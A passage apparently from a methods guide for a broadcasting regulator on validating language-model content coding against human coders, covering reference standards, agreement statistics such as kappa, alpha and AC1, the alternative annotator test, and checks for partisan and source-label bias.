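Researchers have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct code and that coders disagree because someone made a mistake. A classic 1979 method estimates each coder's error rate and the unknown correct codes together, so that error-prone coders count for less. Coders do make mistakes, and Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which coders contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time.

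*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a language model to find such slips. The researchers put the human label in the prompt and ask the model to do the coding task. If the model still returns a different label, they treat the human label as unreasonable and replace it. This may be a good way to clean training data, but it is unsuitable for building a reference standard because the agency would be testing a model against answers that a model had already edited.

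The opposing view is that some disagreement is part of the construct. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a public collection of posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. For 43 per cent of the disputed posts in the test set, all three found the post objectionable and differed only over whether it was hateful or offensive.

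The coders had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The highlights of coders who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of coders who chose the same label, and some pairs marked exactly the same words and still disagreed. Misreading should have led them to highlight different words, so they seem to have seen the same thing but applied different thresholds for hatred. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three coders and no information about who they were, they can't separate cultural differences from personal quirks or noise.

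They also trained three small classifiers, using the majority label, the proportions of votes, or each coder's own labels. All three were about 80 per cent accurate or better on unanimous posts and 55 to 58 per cent accurate on disputed ones. The low accuracy on disputed posts is less telling than it sounds, because they scored the classifiers against the majority label. When coders split two to one, a coder picked at random from the three would match that label only 67 per cent of the time. More worryingly, the classifier trained on majority labels was, on average, 71 per cent confident in its mistakes on posts disputed between hateful and offensive.

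The paper recommends replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm, on the theory that coders would disagree less. But Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that coders vary more when scales are finer. An agency would have to try both the categories and the graded scale on its own material.

A regulator has to reach one decision on each programme, which is a good reason to settle on one code. Majority vote takes the least effort, but it produces no record of the reasons. In adjudication, a senior person or panel decides the items on which coders disagree and writes down why, and the explanation can go into the codebook as a borderline example. However, the reference may come to reflect one adjudicator's views.

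The agency should keep every coder's answer, even after adjudicating a disagreement. If a third of trained coders apply the written rule to a whole programme and clear it, the broadcaster has an arguable case, and the agency should know that before it considers a fine. It should also report the model's accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed items. If the disputes cluster around one phrase in the codebook, the agency should rewrite that phrase and have the affected items coded again.

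### Correcting toward the wrong target

Methods for correcting a model's codes usually treat the human codes as the truth. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines what happens when the human codes are noisy. It uses 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 television advertisements, including judgments of whether an advertisement told a story.

Suppose each extra point on a scale of one-sidedness causes 10 more complaints, and a researcher is trying to estimate this effect. Human scores have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60 per cent of the variation in them reflects real differences between programmes and the rest is noise. The noise spreads the scores out without affecting complaints, so a regression on the human scores gives only 10 × 0.6 = 6 complaints per point. If a regression on the model's scores gives 8, correcting it toward the human result moves the estimate from 8 to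 6, further from the true value of 10. Coding thousands more programmes would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10.

The paper's solution uses a second, independent coder. If the variance of one coder's scores is set at 1, the covariance between two coders' scores is 0.6, because they share only the real differences. The covariance between the first coder's scores and complaints is 10 × 0.6 = 6. An ordinary regression divides 6 by 1 and gets 6. Dividing by 0.6 instead gives 10.

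This works only if the coders' errors are unrelated. If both learned the rules from the same trainer and share the trainer's slant, the calculation counts that slant as a real difference between programmes. The calculation also applies only to scores on a scale. Yes/no codes need a different one, because an error can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0.

A plain count of breaches can be wrong for the same reason. If 100 of 1,000 programmes are in breach, and the coders miss 20 of them and wrongly flag 45 others, they will report 125 breaches. Correcting the model's total to match theirs also gives 125.

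*(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (Overgoor, Knight and Bart, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, treated the human labels more favourably. It reported that models coded some ad features badly, and that this could turn an estimated effect into a significant one in the opposite direction. The later version finds that uncorrected model results are sometimes closer to the underlying quality than human ones, especially on features where people disagree most. Standard checks do not easily reveal which features those are, so an agency can't use the finding as a general reason to trust the model over its coders.

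### Validating without human codes

Hansen, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposes a test for cases where people are too unreliable to serve as a benchmark. The model first labels a passage, say as negative. It then writes many new passages from that label, with some guidance on topic, length and style. If the label captured the original, the new passages should resemble it. Software measures the resemblance and compares it with the level expected for a correct label.

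The test has two preconditions. The model must recover the intended label at least 90 per cent of the time when it labels the passages it has written. Passages written for different labels must also be clearly distinguishable.

Hansen tried this on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled as positive, neutral or negative. Where the human labellers had agreed with one another, 92 per cent of the model's labels matched theirs and the test accepted 82 per cent. Where the labellers had often disagreed, the figures were 65 and 68 per cent. The test accepted some labels that differed from the human ones, and Hansen argues that in these cases the model's labels reflected implications for a share price that people had missed.

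The test can expose a bad definition. When Hansen asked whether a bank's annual filing was "clear" or "vague" without defining the words, the model recovered its own labels only 65 per cent of the time. With definitions, the model met both preconditions, but its labels still failed the main test for three passages out of five. An agency could run a similar test on a draft codebook before paying any coders.

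The test can't show whether a model applies the legal definition of impartiality. Hansen assumes that a true label exists and that the text reflects it. Suppose a model treats any programme without equal airtime as partial. It will label programmes on that basis, write lopsided examples when asked for partial ones, and then recognise those examples as partial. It could pass every stage with a definition that Ofcom has rejected. Hansen considers it very unlikely that errors in reading and writing would cancel out, but this seems more likely for a contested concept, because the model uses the same definition for both. Hansen also notes that the test fails where a model can recognise hate speech but refuses to write it, which rules out using the test on much of the material that regulators care about.

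### A regulator's past decisions

A regulator's published rulings are already a set of human decisions. They carry an authority that no panel of coders has, and they include reasons. They are useful for training coders and as borderline examples in a codebook.

Regulators' rulings are a poor basis for an accuracy rate. Most cases begin with a complaint, so the rulings overrepresent programmes that people were willing to complain about. A programme with no ruling against it may have been compliant, or nobody may have complained, or the regulator may have declined to investigate, as Ofcom did with TalkTV. An agency that codes all of these as compliant will mark a model wrong for finding breaches that the regulator never considered.

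Tonneau and colleagues found that only 20.4 per cent of hateful tweets had disappeared from Twitter five months after they were posted, and that hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than others. Anyone who had used removal as the reference standard would have coded about four in five hateful tweets as acceptable. A broadcasting regulator watches far less material and gives reasons for its findings, so it may miss a smaller share of violations, but nobody can measure that share from its rulings alone.

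Rulings can also be wrong. A reference built in 2024 from Ofcom's decisions would have included the two findings about Jacob Rees-Mogg's programme that the High Court quashed the following year. And because the decisions are public, they may be in a model's training data, so a right answer may come from having memorized the case and not from applying the rule.

An agency that wants an error rate therefore needs a fresh sample, judged by coders who don't know the outcome of any complaint. It can mix a few old cases into their batches with the names removed. If the coders find no violation in a programme that the regulator once fined, the agency should find out whether the codebook or the ruling is wrong.

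## Measure agreement between model and people

After the human coders finish, the agency runs the model over the same items and compares the two sets of codes. Suppose the sample is 1,000 broadcast items chosen at random. The coders flag 50 as breaches, the model flags 80, and 35 items are on both lists.

| | People: breach | People: no breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: breach | 35 | 45 | 80 |
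| Model: no breach | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual statistics come from the four inner cells, but they give very different impressions of the same model.

### Percent agreement, precision and recall

Percent agreement is the share of items that received the same code from both:

(35 + 905) / 1,000 = 94%

Percent agreement can be high even when a model finds no breaches, because most broadcast items are clearly not breaches and each one the model clears counts as a match. If people cleared 950 of 1,000 items, a model that cleared all 1,000 would score 95 per cent.

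Precision and recall leave out the 905 items that nobody flagged.

Precision = items both flagged / items the model flagged = 35 / 80 = 44%

Recall = items both flagged / items people flagged = 35 / 50 = 70%

Precision does not account for missed breaches, so a model that flagged only one blatant breach would have a precision of 100 per cent. A model that flagged all 1,000 items would have a recall of 100 per cent, because recall does not account for false flags. Recall matters more in screening and precision more in individual findings, where this model would be wrong about more than half of the items it flagged. Precision also falls as breaches become rarer, so the model's 44 per cent holds only for material like the sample.

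Researchers often combine these two measures in a score called F1, which is twice the number of items that both the model and the people flagged, divided by the total number of flags on their two lists. Here it is 70 / 130, or 0.54. A more cautious model that flagged 28 items, 21 of them correctly, would have the same F1 (42 / 78) but would miss 29 breaches instead of 15. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports the number of wrongly excluded papers separately for this reason. It studies models that screen research papers.

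A sample of 1,000 also leaves both estimates imprecise. Recall is calculated from only the 50 items that people flagged, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent. The interval for precision runs from about 33 to 55 per cent.

### Agreement beyond chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a measure of how far two coders' agreement exceeds what they would reach by accident:

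kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To work out chance agreement, imagine that the people and the model flag items at random, each at their actual rate. People flag 5 per cent and the model flags 8 per cent, so both would flag 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4 per cent of items and both would clear 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 87.8 per cent. That leaves 12.2 points to gain, and the observed 94 per cent gains 6.2 of them:

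kappa = (0.940 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.51

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha pools the 2,000 codes from the people and the model, of which 130, or 6.5 per cent, were flags. Two codes drawn at random from this pool would differ 12.2 per cent of the time (2 × 0.065 × 0.935). The people and the model differed on 6 per cent of items, so alpha is 1 − 6 / 12.2, which is also about 0.51.

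Kappa and alpha diverge when one coder flags far more items than the other. If the model flagged 300 items, including all 50 that people flagged, kappa would be 0.22 and alpha 0.13. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, and coders with very different rates would agree less often by chance. Alpha is more practical for most agencies because it works with any number of coders, items that some coders left blank, and graded scales as well as yes/no codes.

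Neither kappa nor alpha shows whether the model flags too many items or too few. If the people had flagged 80 items and the model 50, with the same 35 in common, both statistics would still be 0.51. But precision would be 70 per cent and recall 44 per cent, so the model would miss more than half of the breaches instead of flagging too many items.

### Why kappa falls when breaches are rare

The model in the example catches 70 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 4.7 per cent of the other items. The table keeps both rates fixed and varies only the number of breaches among the 1,000 items. Its last column shows AC1, an alternative to kappa that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed.

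| Items people flag | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.95 |

As breaches become rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the model is no better or worse at coding. When almost every item is a 0, two coders who guess will nearly always both choose 0. Chance agreement then approaches observed agreement, so kappa becomes one small number divided by another, and small changes move it a lot. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts the reasoning from court judgments, kappa was erratic on ratings that nearly all fell in one category, but it was 0.91 for a count spread well across its range.

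This behaviour, known as the kappa paradox, has led many researchers to switch to AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) sets out. For a yes/no code the term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of flags in the pooled codes. In the example, that gives 12.2 per cent:

AC1 = (0.940 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.122) = 0.93

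Gwet assumed that coders guess only on items they find hard, and he estimated how often they guess from how evenly the labels are spread. If nearly every label is the same, his formula gives a very low estimate of guessing. That is reasonable for weather forecasts and football results, but we learn little from it about the few programmes near the line. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes AC1's chance term as independent of how often coders use each label, but the term is calculated from those frequencies.

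The same study also reports PABAK, a version of kappa that assumes both labels are equally common. For a yes/no code, this sets chance agreement at 50 per cent, so PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Here it is 0.88, which adds no information to the 94 per cent agreement.

The case for AC1 is its stability. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample when samples were small and labels were unevenly distributed. But it also cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who argue that AC1 uses a different model of chance and so measures something different from kappa.

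A model that cleared all 1,000 items would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.95, higher than the 0.93 of the model that finds 35 of the 50 breaches. An enforcement agency that chose between the two on AC1 would pick the one that finds no breaches. Something similar can happen with human coders. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI harms on social media, kappa fell to zero in subsets where one coder gave every item the same label. The study attributes this to the paradox and treats the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. But a coder who gives every item the same label has not shown that they can tell the categories apart.

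Kappa's sensitivity to rare breaches is therefore a useful warning, but it makes kappa values hard to compare. Two regulators using the same model on different mixes of programmes will get different kappas, as will one regulator that oversamples likely breaches one year but not the next. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they trust. When there are several categories, agencies should do this for each one, because an average can hide a category that nobody codes reliably.

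### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.80 and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The rule goes back to a study of violence on American television in the late 1960s. Krippendorff and his colleagues on that study reported variables with a reliability above 0.8 and used those between 0.67 and 0.8 only with great caution. He later offered this practice as a guideline in his textbook, and it became a convention.

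Another common scale comes from the biostatisticians Landis and Koch, who labelled ranges of kappa in 1977. *Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises their labels as "moderate" for values from 0.41 to 0.60, "substantial" from 0.61 to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above 0.80. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The invented model's 0.51 is moderate on their scale, but on Krippendorff's it is too low even for tentative conclusions.

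Nobody set these thresholds with sanctions in mind. Krippendorff wrote that a content analysis that informs a legal decision needs a much higher standard than one that supports scholarly exploration. Suppose an improved model flags 50 items and the people flag 50, with 41 in common. Kappa is 0.81, "almost perfect", but the people cleared nine of the 50 items the model flagged, nearly one in five. That error rate could be acceptable in a study of political trends, but not when each flag could lead to a sanction against a broadcaster.

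Some methodologists would rule out certain uses regardless of the agreement score. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, advise business researchers against model annotation for individual assessments with legal or material consequences, and for constructs whose validity is contested. At most, they would allow it in these cases as an advisory signal under strict human oversight. Impartiality findings fall into both categories. Using a model for screening, with human review of every flag, would fit the exception.

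### Comparing the model with a panel member

A fixed threshold doesn't account for how hard the task is. If trained people reach an alpha of only 0.6 with one another, it seems unfair to demand 0.8 from a model. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon and colleagues instead propose testing whether the model agrees with a panel at least as well as a member of the panel does.

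At least three people code the same items independently. The test then removes each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining coders. For example, Amira, Chloe and the model code a programme as a breach, and Ben clears it. With Ben removed, the model matches both remaining coders and Ben matches neither, so the model does better. With Amira removed, Ben and Chloe disagree, so the model and Amira each match one of them, and the tie counts in favour of both.

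The model's advantage probability over the removed person is the share of items on which it does at least as well as that person. The person's advantage probability over the model is calculated the same way. A statistical test checks whether the model's figure is higher than the person's figure minus a margin. The process repeats for every member of the panel, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against enough of them, which means at least two when there are three coders.

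Because a model costs less than a person, the margin lets it do somewhat worse and still qualify. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), which tested an automatic judge of chatbot answers against three graduate students, used a margin of 0.15, the value that Calderon and colleagues suggest for skilled coders. Allowing a margin is sensible for a researcher who both saves the money and suffers from the errors. In enforcement, the agency saves the money but the broadcaster suffers from the errors, so the agency ought to justify any margin it allows.

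This test can also mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose three coders flag the same 50 of 1,000 items and a model flags nothing. The model ties with each person on 950 items and loses on 50, so its advantage probability is 95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for each person. The 5-point gap is within a 15-point margin, so the model passes against all three. An agency can avoid this by running the test separately on the items that somebody flagged, where this model would lose every time.

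The test's main limit is that a model can pass easily when the coders agree poorly, because it only has to agree with them about as well as they agree with one another. Suppose three coders flip coins and the model does the same. When one coder is removed, the other two agree half the time, and in those cases the model does at least as well as the removed coder three times out of four. When the other two split, the model always ties with the removed coder. Its advantage probability is therefore 87.5 per cent, and with enough items it will pass. Passing shows only that the model could serve as one of the coders. The agency still has to show that the panel was reliable, by reporting how well the people agreed with one another.

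Each panel member must also code enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs of texts. That was too few to test the model meaningfully against any one person, so the paper reported only the advantage probability. Three regulatory staff who each code several hundred programmes are far better for this test than several hundred volunteers who each code a handful.

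### Fourteen studies coded again

The largest comparison is *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), in which Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models recode the texts from 14 published political science studies and compared the results with the original labels. Yang (2025), announcing the paper, called the models' reliability against those labels "pretty low" and their reliability with one another only moderate.

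According to published reading notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 against the original labels and from 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Changing the model changed a study's conclusion 37 per cent of the time. Percent agreement was often high while alpha was low, because many categories were unbalanced. Models did better where the text stated the evidence and worse where a coder had to infer something, which is a problem for coding impartiality.

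The low alphas do not show that the models were wrong. Some of the original labels came from older classifiers rather than people, so either the classifier or the language model could be at fault when they disagree. The changed conclusions are more worrying, since they show that the choice of model affects the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found the same in an education study. The estimated effect of a teaching programme was 0.44 when people scored the pupils' essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when each of eight models scored them. Averaging the models would not have recovered the human figure, because all eight estimates were below it.

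### Near-perfect scores on sarcastic posts

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reports far better results. The study introduces ContentBench, a public test whose first set contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. Coders sort the posts into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. In September 2025 Haman ran 59 mostly inexpensive models on the set. The ten best agreed with the reference labels on 97 to 99.8 per cent of posts and could code 50,000 posts for one to five dollars.

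The models had the most trouble with sarcasm. Only 11 of the 59 recognised the mockery in a post gushing over a mindfulness trial that raised exam marks by 0.8 points out of 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, scored 79.6 per cent on the half of the set that balances the five categories, so studies that tested only models of that generation are a poor guide to what current models can do. Small models still struggle with sarcasm, and Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4 per cent of the hardest sarcastic posts.

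The way the reference labels were made explains much of the high score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, then labelled them along with Claude Opus 4.1, and a post entered the set only if all three models agreed. Haman checked every label afterwards but did not have independent people code the posts. This procedure removes borderline cases, as Haman acknowledges, so the results apply to clearly classifiable posts. Seven of the ten best models also come from Google or OpenAI, whose larger models wrote and labelled the posts. These seven may simply be good models, but their similarity to the larger ones could have raised their scores.

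Haman chose half of the 1,000 posts because they were sarcastic and GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread them. The other half, which is balanced, contains 100 more sarcastic posts. In total, 600 posts are sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 60 per cent.

### Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also used 14 political science studies. They drew 100 random texts from each and had 13 models code them. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, coded the same texts from the same written codebooks. They did not train together or discuss hard cases, because the models could not have benefited from those conversations.

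The coders' agreement with one another was mostly poor. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for whether a campaign message was negative down to −0.02 for whether a speech was emotive, which is no better than chance. Only three of the 14 studies reached 0.667, and only one reached 0.80. Rare categories partly explain the low alphas. In four studies, the coders agreed on more than 85 per cent of texts but had an alpha below 0.45.

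With only 100 texts, a single code can also change kappa a lot. If two coders flag the same three texts and no others, kappa is 1. If one coder clears one of those texts, kappa drops to 0.80, and clearing a second lowers it to 0.49.

The models did about as well as the people. Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into two groups of seven:

| | Average alpha among the three people | Alpha between each model and the people |
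|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. Another 165 online workers, who each coded 20 texts from one study, agreed with the three coders much less than the models did.

Models and people also tended to have difficulty with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. When they did, the models matched the third coder on about 89 per cent of texts in the better group of studies and 81 per cent in the other. When they did not, the figures were 66 and 65 per cent. The models also disagreed with one another far more on the texts that people disagreed about.

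The result for the three students might only show that people without specialist training have trouble with the same texts as the models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recruited five specialists with doctorates for two of the studies and gave them 20 texts from each. The models had agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the other half. The specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed and 60 per cent of the time on the others. The samples are small, but disagreement between the models identified texts that experts found hard, without any input from experts.

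In one study, about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, a rewritten codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases reduced the disagreement. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, still just short of 0.667, and several recent models came close to that. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions.

### Why the verdicts differ

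On a quick reading, these studies variously find that models code poorly, almost perfectly, or as well as people. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared the models with and which texts they kept.

| | Texts | Reference | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | From 14 published studies | The studies' own labels, by people or classifiers | Alpha |
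| Haman | 1,000 invented posts, with borderline ones removed | Three large models in full agreement | Percent agreement |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 100 random texts from each of 14 studies | Three people who used the same codebook as the models | Alpha, compared with alpha among the people |

Haman's result is the easiest to reconcile with the others. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models did well on the texts that people agreed about, and ContentBench contains only posts of roughly that kind. Its percentages also can't be compared with alphas, which are lower for the same codes whenever a category is rare. A regulator can conclude that cheap models can detect quite subtle tone in clear cases, but can conclude nothing about the disputed cases that end up in court.

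The other two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Yang and colleagues' alphas of 0.12 to 0.41 against published labels look low against a threshold of 0.80. Nakamura and colleagues' alphas on the texts that people found hard are not much higher, at 0.29 to 0.44, but look acceptable because the people did no better. The original coders may also have agreed on rules in training that never reached the published codebook, and a model given only the published description would not have those rules.

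The study by Nakamura and colleagues supports the conclusion that recent models apply a bare written codebook about as consistently as intelligent people who have had no training in it. It does not support their stronger conclusion, that agreement rates leave little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. An enforcement agency should have a trained team, and its model has to match that team. Even equal agreement would not prove that either was right, since people and models can agree for the wrong reasons.

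For an agency, the more useful finding is that disagreement clusters on particular texts. In the invented example, the people and the model differed on 60 items. The agency can give those 60 to new coders, mixed with a sample of the items on which the two agreed, without saying which are which. If the new coders mostly side with the original coders, the model is making mistakes and the agency needs a better model or prompt. If they split, the rule is unclear, and replacing the model will not help. The sample is needed because some of the agreed items will be wrong too, and rechecking only the disagreements will never find those errors.

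## Check that the model measures the construct: the case of impartiality

A model can agree closely with trained human coders while responding to something other than the rule. Suppose a regulator wants to know which of 100 phone-ins left one side's view unanswered. Callers lose their tempers in 40 of them, and 36 of those are one-sided. Of the 60 calm phone-ins, 6 are one-sided. A program that ignored the codebook and flagged every angry phone-in would match the human codes on 90 of the 100, with a kappa of 0.79. But if the regulator then used it on a station whose presenter calmly puts one party's case every night, the program would clear almost every broadcast because it detects anger, not one-sidedness.

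Anger correlated with one-sidedness in the first sample but not on the new station. Tone, topic, the outlet's name and the speaker's politics can all mislead a coder in the same way. For enforcement, this is worse than random error because such features tend to be typical of particular broadcasters. A station with furious callers would be falsely flagged year after year.

### When people and the model share a mistake

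*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita 2026) collects cases in which agreement hid the problem. In one, ChatGPT and human raters scored how attracted couples were from transcripts of their speed dates. The researchers could check the scores because they knew which couples had exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the exchange of contact details at only about 0.12. Both had read negative words as rejection, although in these conversations negative words were weakly associated with attraction.

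In another case, four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes that trained sociologists had drawn up. For ten of the codes, the models' errors depended on whether the speaker was a refugee or a host. On low ambition for a child's education, the errors were 48 per cent more negative for refugees than for hosts, enough to create a pattern that was not in the interviews. A classifier trained on the sociologists' own codes made such errors on only one of the 19 codes, so the task was feasible. If the two groups had been presenters at two radio stations, a regulator could have reported that one station was more partial only because its presenters talked differently.

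The wording of a prompt can also change what a model measures. Moral foundations theory sorts moral judgements into a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and authority. When researchers asked GPT-4 about each concern separately, it found only about 15 per cent of the comments that people had coded as authority. When others listed all the concerns at once and asked which applied, it applied far too many labels, and only 13 to 19 per cent of them were right.

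Pita argues that when a model is given a whole codebook in one prompt and returns a single code, nobody can tell whether it checked the conditions or reacted to words that usually accompany them. The paper proposes a way to find out but has no data; a test followed a month later.

### One codebook, asked two ways

In *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), Pita tested AMALIA, a small model that Portugal built with public money, alongside two larger open models. The construct was authority. A text counts if it takes a stance on obedience or order, judges somebody as a holder of power, or defends or rejects hierarchy and tradition. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a policy is not enough.

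The corpus was 748 Reddit texts that trained people had already coded in English. Another model translated them into colloquial European Portuguese without access to the codes. Pita formed hypotheses on 300 of the texts, registered them publicly, and then tested them on the other 448.

Each model coded every text in two ways. In one, it received the whole codebook and answered yes or no. In the other, it answered seven narrow questions separately and quoted the words that supported each answer. A fixed rule then combined four of these answers, coding authority as present if the text referred to an authority or the social order and also either took a stance on obedience or judged the power-holder. A stance on hierarchy or tradition as values was enough by itself. The other three questions asked about neighbouring moral concerns and were used only for diagnosis.

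If a model can apply the theory, both routes should match the human codes about equally well. Pita calls the difference between the two routes' F1 scores the recovery gap.

| Model and language of instructions | F1, whole codebook | F1, separate questions | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
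| GPT-OSS 120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

The table covers all 748 texts. On the 448 held out for the test, AMALIA's gaps were almost the same (0.358 and 0.436). GPT-OSS nearly closed the gap on the same texts, so neither the translation nor the questions can be the main cause. Judged by agreement alone, AMALIA looks only slightly worse than models eight to thirteen times its size.

Pita concludes that the theory accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance, but the gap doesn't quite prove that. One of the narrow questions was only whether an authority or the social order was present. Under Portuguese instructions, AMALIA coded this as present in 18 per cent of the 448 texts, although people had found the whole construct in half of the corpus. AMALIA may be bad at short literal questions, which would produce a large gap however it reached its other answers.

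The errors are more direct evidence. AMALIA flagged 46 texts that the human coders had unanimously cleared. A panel attributed 36 of these flags to surface signals, such as general moral outrage or the presence of a powerful person. But the panel consisted of copies of one language model, Claude Fable 5, prompted to read charitably or sceptically. The two readers agreed on 63 per cent of the texts, and a third pass settled the rest.

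The agreement was also less impressive than it looks. Half of the 748 texts were positive, so a program that answered "authority" every time would have scored an F1 of 0.67. AMALIA scored four points above that with Portuguese instructions and below it with English ones. The human coders had disagreed about 317 of the 374 positive texts.

Pita acknowledges that even a gap near zero would show only that a model can reach the codes through the evidence the theory requires, not that it did so when it saw the whole codebook at once. The study covers one construct, one national model and one kind of text, and the translations kept the codes assigned to the English originals. It does show that the check is affordable, since it cost about €30 and took about 90 minutes of human reading.

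The method suits a narrow indicator of impartiality. The entry for an unanswered view, given earlier, breaks into three questions. Does anybody argue for a position? Was the subject in political dispute on the date of broadcast? Does anybody put or fairly summarise a significant opposing position, including in a question to a guest? A programme gets a 1 if the first two answers are yes and the third is no. The agency compares these codes with the codes from the single prompt, and a reviewer reads the quoted passages where the two differ. A broadcaster can dispute any of the three answers.

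The method is much harder to use for due impartiality as a whole, because someone must first specify the construct's parts.

### Swap the parties

To check for partisan cues, the agency can take a few hundred items, replace the names of a party and its leaders with those of a rival, change nothing else, and run both versions in separate sessions. It should also run some items twice unchanged, since a model may change a few codes at random. Then it counts the changes in each direction. If 14 items lose their flag when Labour becomes Conservative and 13 gain one, the name only adds noise. If 25 lose it and 2 gain one, the model is more likely to flag an item when it names Labour.

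Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) ran this experiment in *LLMs as annotators*, using 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ten people had coded the same statements in an earlier study. The researchers had two OpenAI models and two Meta models classify each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration, both without a label and with each of four party labels. The Green label raised the chance of "positive" by 13.9 percentage points. The far-right Freedom Party label raised the chance of "negative" by 17.2 points. The effect remained when the researchers told the models to disregard party labels.

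Party labels also sway human coders, but less. The study's preprint, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), reports that the Green label raised the chance of "positive" by 22 points for people and 45.6 points for the models. The 45.6 and the 13.9 come from the same codes. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including many so clear that no label could change how they were coded. The 45.6 describes a typical statement, whose chance of "positive" rises from about 14 to 60 per cent on the published coefficients. The human coders reacted only to the labels of the Greens and the Freedom Party, whereas the models also reacted to those of the two centrist parties.

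An average agreement score would have hidden part of this effect. GPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 for statements labelled centre-left and 0.37 for those labelled far right. All four models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. An agency can measure it on its own model in an afternoon.

A party name can help a coder interpret a statement. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" may well mean different things from the Greens and the Freedom Party, and a coder who knows Austrian politics would be right to take that into account. The codebook has to specify whether the speaker's identity counts. It shouldn't count when the question is whether a view went unanswered. Some swaps also produce implausible items, such as a Green minister defending a new coal mine. The agency should drop those items because a model may react to the oddity.

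### Hide or change the source

The same procedure works for outlets. The agency can present one transcript as coming from the BBC, from GB News and from an unnamed station, and count the codes that change.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contentious topics, and then all four rated how far they agreed with each one. Each model rated each statement once with no author given and nine times with different descriptions of its author, making 192,000 ratings in total. With no author given, average agreement was above 90 per cent almost throughout. Ratings fell when the author was described as "a person from China". On politics and international relations, they fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, 14.2 for Grok 2 and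 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the text was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support Beijing's position. On the war in Gaza, the reported shifts were under two points. These models are no longer current, and they were rating agreement rather than impartiality. But the results show that the effect of a source label can vary greatly by subject, so an agency has to test the subjects it regulates.

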